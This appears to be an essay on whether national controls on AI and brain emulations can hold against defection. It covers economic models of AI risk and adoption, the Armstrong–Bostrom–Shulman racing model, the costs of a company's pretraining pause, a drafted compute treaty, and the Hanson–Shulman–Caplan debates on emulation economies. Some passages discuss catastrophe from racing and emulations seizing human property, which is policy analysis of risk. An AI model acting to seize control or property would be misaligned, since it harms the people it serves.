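| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk, but longer lives justify a large one. In the model, halving the death rate would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and extra years don't become less valuable to people the way extra money does.

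These cutoffs compare using AI with never using it, whereas a slowdown only postpones it. Jones's formula can be extended to a delay. With γ at 2 and a 4% chance of extinction, waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers the chance to about 3.9%. If AI would also halve the death rate, the wait has to lower the chance to about 3.4%. Society loses little from a year's delay in this model because it still gets nearly all the benefits later. The case for a short delay therefore depends mostly on whether developers can use the time to make AI safer, which Jones doesn't try to estimate. He also says he made up the yearly risks of 1% and 2% for illustration.

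### When slow adoption is best

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how fast an economy should adopt a new technology that might turn out to be disastrous. In their main example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if so it takes 20 years to arrive on average. If no disaster has happened, the chance that one is still to come falls to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40. Waiting is useful because half the industries using the technology when disaster strikes can't go back to the old one, and they suffer damage of one to five times their output every year afterward.

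An industry should adopt the technology once the extra output it would gain now exceeds

μ × λ × η × L

where μ is the chance that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive (1 in 20), η is the chance of being unable to go back (1 in 2), and L is the value of everything the industry would lose from then on. With 0.6 percentage points of extra growth from the new technology, the best path takes about 40 years to reach full adoption. With 1.8 points of extra growth, it takes almost 60 years.

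In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, because they assume that the damage it does grows as fast as its capability. Suppose an industry's damage is three times its output, for a net loss of 2 a year for every 1 it produces. At a discount rate of 4%, a loss of 2 that grows by 2.6% a year has a present value of 2 ÷ (0.04 − 0.026), or about 143. If the loss grows by 3.8% a year, its present value is 1,000. With faster growth, the industry should therefore wait to adopt the technology until it is much more confident that no disaster is coming.

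The 60-year figure depends heavily on setting the growth rate just below the discount rate, where small changes in either rate change the figure enormously. In industries where the damage is smaller than the benefit, the result reverses, and they should adopt a faster-growing technology sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed however much it uses the technology. Gans (2024) finds that if people learn about harms mainly by using AI, faster adoption is usually better, especially when they can reverse it.

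The model does support some regulation. Private companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A government can improve on this by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous industries until it knows more. But the model concerns the use of AI more than its development, and it includes only one society, so it leaves out rivals that could take advantage of a delay.

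### How rivalry erodes caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models that rivalry as a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the chance that the world avoids disaster. Each team's enmity, also between 0 and 1, measures how much it dislikes a safe victory by a rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

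Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the other team can win by choosing just under s − 0.3. With enmity at 1, a team that loses gets nothing, so the other team will take that chance whenever s is above 0.3. The leader therefore chooses 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. With enmity at 0.5, the other team is content to lose unless s is above 0.6, so the leader can choose 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. A bigger lead also lets the leader be more careful without losing.

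Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous because the top two are then likely to be closer in capability. Giving teams more information about capabilities usually makes it more dangerous too. If two bitter rivals have capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50% when neither knows any capability, even its own, but averages 67% when both know both capabilities. Publishing perplexity scores could therefore make a race more dangerous unless developers have also agreed on limits. The model doesn't include such agreements, and each team makes only one decision, whereas real companies can respond to what their rivals do.

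### What a delay costs the company that makes it

In the racing model, a leader can be careful because it is ahead, but a delay on its own uses up some of that lead. If a rival is three months (13 weeks) behind and keeps its pace, a six-week delay uses up 46% of the lead. The table shows the same calculation for other estimates.

| Who made the estimate | What it compares | Lead | Share used by a six-week delay |
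|---|---|---|---|
| Sebastian Raschka, December 2026 | Best open-weight model, which is Chinese, with the best public closed ones | 3 months | 46% |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models in cybersecurity | 6–7 months | 20–23% |
| Sacks, June 2026 | China and the United States | 6–9 months | 15–23% |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Chinese and American models | Rarely more than 6–12 months | 12–23% |

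Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated the gap from general benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. Epoch AI, a research group, measured only cybersecurity skill in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Both compared released models. American developers have stronger models they haven't released, so their lead over China may be longer than these estimates.

Anthropic's closest rivals are American, though. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waits alone is therefore likely to lose ground to another American company before it loses any to China. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". A national law would remove this problem by delaying all the American companies together.

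The calculation also assumes that the rival would keep its pace, but rivals partly learn from the leader. They can train a model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation. Willison reports that Anthropic has called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation. Suppose half of a rival's progress depends on copying the leader's newest models. A six-week delay by the leader then slows the rival by three weeks, so the lead shrinks by three weeks instead of six. Keeping a new model private for longer would have a similar effect, even if the leader kept using it internally.

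A six-week delay in pretraining may also set Anthropic back by much less than six weeks, because its other research continues in the meantime. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher. If the estimate is about right, the delay would use up only 2% or 3% of a three-month lead, but it would also give society almost no extra time to prepare.

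Lifland reports that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These are median forecasts with wide ranges, but they suggest that the waiting-period law Amodei wants could use up much of a six-month lead over China if Chinese developers didn't slow down too. That makes the law a much better test of the defection claim than his company's six-week delay.

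### Who could defect

Few governments could host a developer that wanted to escape an American slowdown. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of advanced chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, estimated that about 75% of the computing power in its sample of large AI clusters was in the United States and about 15% was in China. The sample covered at most a fifth of the world's capacity, so these shares are approximate. The United Arab Emirates is building one of the largest sites outside those two countries, but with American chips, which need American export licences. The June 2026 order against Anthropic also showed that Washington was willing to treat a model itself as an export.

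Amodei wants to tighten these limits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says he supports three chip bills, known as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. The last would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location, making them harder to smuggle or move to an unapproved data centre. In Mowshowitz's summary, his answer to worries about China is that the United States has other ways to slow China down and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

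China is the only country well placed to defect from an American slowdown, but it does regulate AI. Since August 2023, companies offering chatbots and similar services to the Chinese public have had to register them and pass a security assessment, and since September 2025 they have had to label AI-generated content. So ITIF is wrong that Chinese companies face no comparable burden at home. But these rules are largely about political content and public order, and they exempt research that a company doesn't offer to the public. A Chinese company could train a very dangerous model and use it internally without breaking these rules.

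Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments announced an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents after a summit in September 2026. They discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. President Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control. According to Voice of America, the US treasury secretary said the two governments had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included this. An incident channel could help to prevent a crisis, but nothing the governments have announced limits what either country may build, so there is no agreed limit for either to break.

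### The argument that the sacrifice is overstated

*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, disputes the idea that a country has to give up safety rules to stay ahead. Abiri argues that technological leads in AI don't last, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He also argues that good rules often help innovation and that unregulated AI makes a country less secure.

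That figure comes from a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The site's rating scale has an arbitrary zero, so a percentage difference between two ratings means little. The best American model's win rate against the best Chinese one fell from about 65% to about 53%, and estimates from late 2026 still put the gap at months rather than years. But a short lead is also an argument against slowing down alone, because a rival can overtake the leader sooner.

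The evidence on innovation is mixed. Biogen and Hoechst had good reason to want clear rules, as Abiri would expect. He also credits environmental standards with creating the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD, but both also received large subsidies, and most studies of clean air rules find that innovation didn't offset the cost of complying. He says investment flows towards regulated markets, yet American venture investment in Europe fell after the GDPR. His examples also mostly concern rules about how companies make and sell products, so they provide little evidence about the cost of a deliberate slowdown.

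The security argument is probably his best. AI that helps people make biological weapons or attack power grids endangers the country that built it as well as others. If most of the harm falls at home, each government is better off controlling the technology whatever its rivals do, as in the second version of the two-country game. This reasoning applies more clearly to misuse than to a race for military advantage, where a government may fear its rival's AI more than its own.

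### A treaty with inspections

Lifland thinks a slowdown within one country can't be long enough, because ensuring that AI much more capable than people is safe will probably take years, and America's lead over China is much shorter. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind.

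Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California research group, have drafted an agreement of this kind. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned AI training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations would need approval and monitoring. People and businesses could keep using existing AI but would forgo future improvements. That would still be a very large loss for companies that expect rapid progress.

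Inspectors would mainly track chips. Governments would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (a leading AI chip from 2022) and keep it in a monitored building. By a rough calculation, 16 of these chips running at 40% of their top speed would take about five years to reach the 10²⁴ limit, so someone with a hidden cluster of that size could do little quickly. A much larger cluster would need a lot of electricity and equipment, which intelligence agencies would be more likely to notice. The agreement would also protect whistleblowers and let inspectors interview researchers.

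Limits on computing weaken as training methods improve. If methods became three times as efficient each year, then after two years a run of 10²⁴ calculations would produce a model that previously needed nine times as many. The agreement would therefore also ban research into more efficient training. That ban would be much harder to enforce than the limit on chips, because the research needs fewer machines and leaves less for inspectors to find.

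A country that broke the agreement would first face trade restrictions and lose its supply of chips. These penalties resemble the trade penalty in the two-country game, and would be most effective against countries that depend on the coalition for trade and chips. As a last resort, members could sabotage or destroy data centres, including those of countries that had never joined. That threat might deter a small country, but it is much less credible against the United States or China because both have nuclear weapons. Each would have to rely mainly on the other's fear of restarting the race. Scher and colleagues accept that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement.

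## Controls on brain emulations

A country that allowed brain emulations freely might quickly outgrow every country that restricted them. Hanson argued in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) that without a world government or strong international agreements, some country would eventually develop emulations, so a ban elsewhere would only delay them. Nobody has emulated a human brain, so the argument rests on economic reasoning.

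To make an emulation, technicians would scan a brain in enough detail to record its cells and their connections, then run a computer model of every cell. They wouldn't need to understand how the brain thinks, just as a programmer can move software to a new kind of computer without knowing how the software works. Hanson's forecast depends only on whether the emulation could do the original person's job, not on whether it would be conscious.

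### Why emulations would be so productive

A person takes about two decades to raise and train. A copy of an emulation would start with everything the original knew, so an employer could train one emulated lawyer and then run a million copies.

Emulations could also run faster than people. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, expects the cost of running an emulation to be roughly proportional to its speed, from a millionth to a million times human speed. An emulation that ran a thousand times faster would do a thousand times as much work per hour for about a thousand times the cost, so each job would cost about the same but finish sooner. That would help with urgent jobs, but Hanson thinks speed would add little to economic growth.

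Saving and deleting copies would lower the cost of each job. An employer could save an emulation's state when it was rested and prepared, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards to free the computer. Hanson calls these short-lived copies "spurs". He estimates that they would cut costs by a factor of two or three, although spurs would give up the chance to learn from their work. Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, gives the example of a plumber who starts each day as a thousand copies. Each copy does a two-hour job, for a total of 2,000 hours of plumbing, and then all but one end. The remaining copy takes the rest of the day off and remembers a life of two-hour working days.

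### Hanson's economy with little regulation

Factories today can quickly make machines but not workers, and a worker with 1,000 machines doesn't produce much more than one with 500. If factories could make workers too, the economy could grow as fast as factories could reproduce themselves. Hanson assumes that it would double every month, compared with about every 15 years now.

One reason Hanson gives is that some 3D printers can make about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, a printer could reproduce itself in about five weeks. His other reason is that the world economy doubled about every 1,000 years in the farming era and doubles about every 15 years now, so growth became roughly 67 times faster. Another jump of that size would give a doubling time of about 12 weeks. He also considers the earlier jump from foraging to farming and estimates a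 doubling time between a week and a month. He admits that this is a weak clue.

Copying would also drive down wages. Suppose a human contract lawyer earns $100 an hour, and a computer that can run an emulated one rents for $5 an hour. An emulated lawyer can borrow the rent for a copy, and the copy can repay the loan from its earnings. She will keep making copies until the wage falls to the lowest amount she thinks makes a copy's life worth living. One lawyer willing to do this is enough to lower the wage for all of them. Hanson predicts that once competing firms have scanned about a thousand people, almost all wages will be no more than about four times the cost of hardware, or about $20 an hour in this example.

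Ordinary people could no longer live on their wages, but those who owned land or shares would become rich as the economy grew. Hanson therefore prefers taxing emulations to banning them, and would give the proceeds to people who would otherwise lose out. But he accepts that a tax would slow growth, so a country that taxed emulations could also fall behind one that didn't.

*The Age of Em* mostly assumes competitive markets with little regulation. In his 2012 talk, Hanson explained that economists can predict such markets fairly reliably and use them as the standard reference point for judging possible rules, but that he was not saying there should be no regulation. He writes in the book that he chose each assumption because it was the most likely or simple enough to analyse. The book mentions laws against copying only briefly, as a variation on the main scenario, so its detailed forecasts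 are not evidence that such laws would fail.

Hanson argues directly, but only briefly, that controls on brain emulations would fail. Afflictor's *A Few Places Will Let Ems Go Wild* reproduces an online discussion in which he predicted that most places would go slowly, with commissions and small trials. He expected a few to let emulations multiply freely, perhaps through neglect, and soon dominate the world economy. In the book, he accepts that strong global coordination could prevent this, but thinks it would require a level of surveillance that is hard to manage.

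### Shulman's superorganisms

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that the most productive workers would be "superorganisms", groups of related copies whose members accepted deletion for the good of the group. A self-interested copy might try to escape before its task ended, but a member of a superorganism would let a fresh copy replace it. The group could then use short-lived copies for almost any quick job, which Shulman thinks might multiply output severalfold.

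A superorganism could also experiment on its members by having thousands of copies each learn a job by a different method. It would then use the best performer as the template for the next round and delete the rest. Its workers could improve with every round, whereas using rested copies gives only a single gain. The group could also test a saved copy's loyalties thoroughly, then replace each working copy before experience changed its views.

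When wages are close to the cost of hardware, a modest advantage can drive out competitors. Suppose ordinary emulations earn $5.50 an hour and pay $5 of it for computing. A superorganism that needs half as much computing for the same work pays $2.50, so it can charge $3 and still make a profit. Ordinary emulations can't cover their computing costs at that price.

Shulman thinks one country could forbid superorganisms, but at a large economic cost. With economies doubling in weeks, a country that allowed them could soon hold most of the world's economic and military power, and other governments might drop their rules to prevent that. A country with superorganisms might also be more willing to fight. Shulman imagines a war in which the attacker wins but loses 90% of its population. Self-interested citizens would each face a 90% chance of death, whereas a superorganism could build new computers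 and replace its lost members with copies.

Hanson disagreed in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. Copies that adapt to different jobs are hard to merge again, so a group that keeps returning to one saved version loses much of what its members learn. Shared values also take a lot of effort to maintain. Human societies have achieved strong loyalty in small teams but much less in whole nations, and Hanson saw no reason why emulations would form civilisation-sized superorganisms. He thought contracts and property rights would provide most of the same gains. For example, an emulation could agree before being copied that the copy would end when it could no longer pay for its computer.

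If Hanson is right, a ban on superorganisms would cost a country little, because firms could get similar results by contract. A ban on deletion would still be expensive, because those contracts also depend on deleting copies.

### What each control would remove

Governments could restrict emulations in several ways, and each would remove a different source of productivity.

| Control | What it would remove | What it would leave |
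|---|---|---|
| Limit on copying | Workers that factories can produce as quickly as machines | Speed and saved states |
| Minimum wage | Copies for jobs worth less than the minimum | Copying, speed and deletion in better-paid jobs |
| Ban on deletion | Cheap short-lived copies and large experiments | Copying and speed |
| Consent rules | Forced work and experiments on unwilling copies | Anything a willing emulation accepts |

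A strict limit on copying would do the most economic damage, because it would make labour scarce again and so end the fast growth that Hanson predicts. A minimum wage would have a similar but milder effect. If the minimum were $50 an hour, nobody would make copies for work worth $20 an hour, even if the computing cost only $5.

The cost of a ban on deletion would depend on what the law allowed instead. Hanson suggests that emulations could retire at a thousandth of human speed, which would cost very little per copy, but retired copies would accumulate. Suppose a computer runs copies one after another at human speed, and each retires after an hour. After 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, the retired copies would need as much computing as the working one. If they retired at a millionth of human speed, this would take more than a century. A law that let firms slow copies almost to a standstill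 would cost them little, but it would also do little for the copies.

Consent rules would cost little if many emulations were willing to work, since copies of one willing lawyer could fill the whole market for lawyers. The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, expects emulations to start out as slaves. He argues on his blog Bet On It that the law would not regard them as human, and that employers could choose docile people to copy. Hanson wrote in *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, that he could find no good reason to think they would all be slaves. He also expects wages so low that owning a slave would bring little extra profit.

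Hanson and Caplan also disagree about whether fear makes skilled people work better. Hanson says threats of pain seem useful only for routine physical labour. Caplan replies that Stalin's nuclear scientists worked in fear of execution and succeeded quickly. If Caplan is right, consent rules would remove a source of output. But the docile workers he expects employers to choose would probably consent anyway, so the rules might change little.

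### How a small difference compounds

Suppose two countries start with equal economies. One has no controls and its economy doubles every month, while controls make the other grow 10% more slowly. After a year the free economy has doubled 12 times and the controlled one 10.8 times, so the free one is 2^(12 − 10.8), or about 2.3, times as large. With today's doubling time of 15 years, the same gap would take 180 years to appear.

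A late start would put a country even further behind. If two countries' economies both doubled every month but one started six months later, its economy would be 64 times smaller (2⁶) for as long as that growth lasted. At today's growth rate, a six-month delay would leave it only about 2% smaller.

Some controls would probably slow growth by more than 10%. Suppose computers for emulations make up half the cost of expanding the economy, and a ban on deletion doubles the computing needed for each job. Expansion then costs 50% more, so the economy takes a month and a half to double instead of one month. A rule that raised costs would lower the growth rate in Hanson's economy because factories would also make the workers, whereas in today's economy it might lower output once and then leave growth much as before.

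A country that refused to join a control would probably also start with a much smaller economy than the countries that joined had together. The last column of the table assumes that it starts with a tenth of world output.

| Doubling time in controlled countries | Free economy's size after a year, from equal starts | Time for a free country with a tenth of world output to overtake the rest |
|---|---|---|
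| 1.1 months (10% slower growth) | 2.3 times | 32 months |
| 1.5 months | 16 times | 9.5 months |
| 2 months | 64 times | 6.3 months |

Hanson expects the era of emulations to last only a year or two before another kind of economy replaces it. With a 10% gap, the free country would still be behind when the era ended. The case against mild controls is therefore much weaker than the case against controls that halve growth.

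### Caplan's doubts about monthly doubling

All these figures depend on an economy that doubles every month. In an exchange published by Econlib (2016), Caplan called one in a million a "generous" estimate of the chance of that, even if emulations existed. In his original review of the book, also on Econlib, he mentions shortages of natural resources and good locations, and says zoning laws alone might prevent such growth. People, working at ordinary human speed, would also have to do any essential job that emulations did badly. Caplan expects even the most welcoming country to keep many regulatory hurdles, especially for a technology that threatens those in power.

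In *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson answered that people could have made the same objection before farming or industry began. Obstacles delayed those changes but didn't prevent them. He thinks a city or nation would have a strong reason to remove such obstacles if doing so might let it dominate the world. Caplan replied that monthly doubling would mean overcoming an accelerating series of bottlenecks.

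Electricity could quickly become such a bottleneck. A country that began with one gigawatt of computing and doubled it every month would need 4,096 gigawatts after a year if its computers became no more efficient. That is more than the world's average electricity use today. Hanson expects emulations to use much more efficient computers, which would postpone the problem, but the country would still have to build everything else at the same pace.

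Caplan would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's annual growth rate. At that rate the economy would double about every seven and a half years, and with a 10% gap in growth rates, the free country would take 90 years to become 2.3 times as large as the country with controls. Even if the economy doubled every year, far faster than any in history, governments would have 12 years to respond before the difference in size became that large.

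### Whether governments could hold together

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, worries that unrestrained competition would eliminate much of what makes life worth living. Copies that only worked might displace emulations that spent time on friendship, art or jokes. In a worse case, firms would break minds into specialised modules until nobody conscious remained. Bostrom sees no strong reason for or against expecting this. If competition does lead that way, he thinks only a "singleton" could prevent it, meaning a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, such as a world government.

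Bostrom also argues that a guaranteed minimum income would soon go bankrupt if emulations could copy themselves freely. If their number doubled every week while the economy doubled every month, after three months there would be about 8,000 times as many emulations to support in an economy only eight times as large. A government that wanted to guarantee an income would therefore have to limit copying too.

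Shulman thinks emulations could make a global agreement easier to enforce. Two rival countries could send joint inspection teams made up of copies loyal to each side. After an inspection, they would return the inspectors to an earlier saved state, so neither side could use what its inspectors had learned to plan an attack. But he warns that a government could also use loyal copies to watch every citizen and create a permanent dictatorship. Countries would need emulations to carry out the joint inspections, so the inspections could not enforce a ban on developing emulations.

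Delaying the research could make the effects of brain emulation more abrupt. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that emulation would probably be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. They also suggest, less confidently, that it would be safer to scan brains before scientists fully understand them, since more emulations would then exist at the start. Hanson made a similar argument in 1994, adding that a delay would increase inequality because, with cheaper computers, the first few people to become emulations could fill most jobs before anyone else had a chance. These arguments count against slowing the research, but they don't apply to limits on copying once emulations exist.

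Eckersley and Sandberg also expect emulation to be comparatively safe if owners can protect their computers, but it could destabilise relations between countries if computing power is easy to steal. A small group might then get round a limit on copying by using other people's machines.

Hanson later described a reason why few governments might defect. In *The World Forager Elite*, an Overcoming Bias post written during the COVID pandemic, he argues that regulators worldwide follow a consensus among educated elites and fear more blame for a failure if they have broken with it. For example, countries copied American rules on aviation and radio frequencies, and China kept to the consensus against human cloning although many had expected it to break away. Hanson concludes that policy has varied far more over time than between countries. This conclusion fits the near-universal bans on gene-edited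 babies, but not his own prediction that a few places would let emulations multiply freely.

The two views are partly compatible. Hanson says that only a few countries may be able to use a new technology at first, and that their rules often become the standard elsewhere. If those countries restricted emulations early, later ones might follow. But he also expects countries to conform less in a world of emulations, and thinks major wars weakened conformity in the past. Fear of a rival whose economy was doubling every month would probably weaken it too. Governments would also have little time to react. Hanson (2026), in *Why Excess Regulation?*, describes them as much slower to adapt than the economies they regulate. At that growth rate, an economy would become about 4,000 times larger in the year a parliament might take to change a law.

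A government might also restrict emulations because they threatened its own people. Caplan points out that emulations would live through thousands of years in one human year. If each generation had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, and a hundred generations passed, the chance over the year would be about 40%. Hanson thinks it is reasonable to hope, though he offers no guarantee, that emulations would leave people's property alone, much as workers today don't rob the retired. His reason is that emulations and people would depend on the same laws and banks. A government that took this danger seriously would have reason to keep its controls whatever its rivals did, as in the earlier game where most of the harm falls at home.

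### The premises that matter most

The speed of growth matters more than any other premise. If Hanson is right that the economy would double every month, even a moderate control could leave a country far behind before governments had finished negotiating a treaty. On Caplan's view, emulations would be an ordinary case of the defection problem, and governments would have decades to deal with it.

The argument also depends on a country being able to grow quickly while others oppose it. Bitcoin miners moved their machines out of China within months, and owners of emulations could send the software abroad even faster. But a small country would soon need more chips than it could make, and the countries that had accepted controls could refuse to supply it. A large country with its own chip factories would be much harder to stop.

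Finally, Hanson assumes that emulations arrive before artificial intelligence can match human workers at a competitive price. In 2016 he expected AI research to be less than halfway to human-level abilities when the first emulations appeared. That order now looks unlikely, since AI agents already do much of the work of programmers and nobody has emulated a human brain. If AI takes over most jobs first, a country that allowed emulations would gain much less from them, and other governments would have less reason to allow them too.
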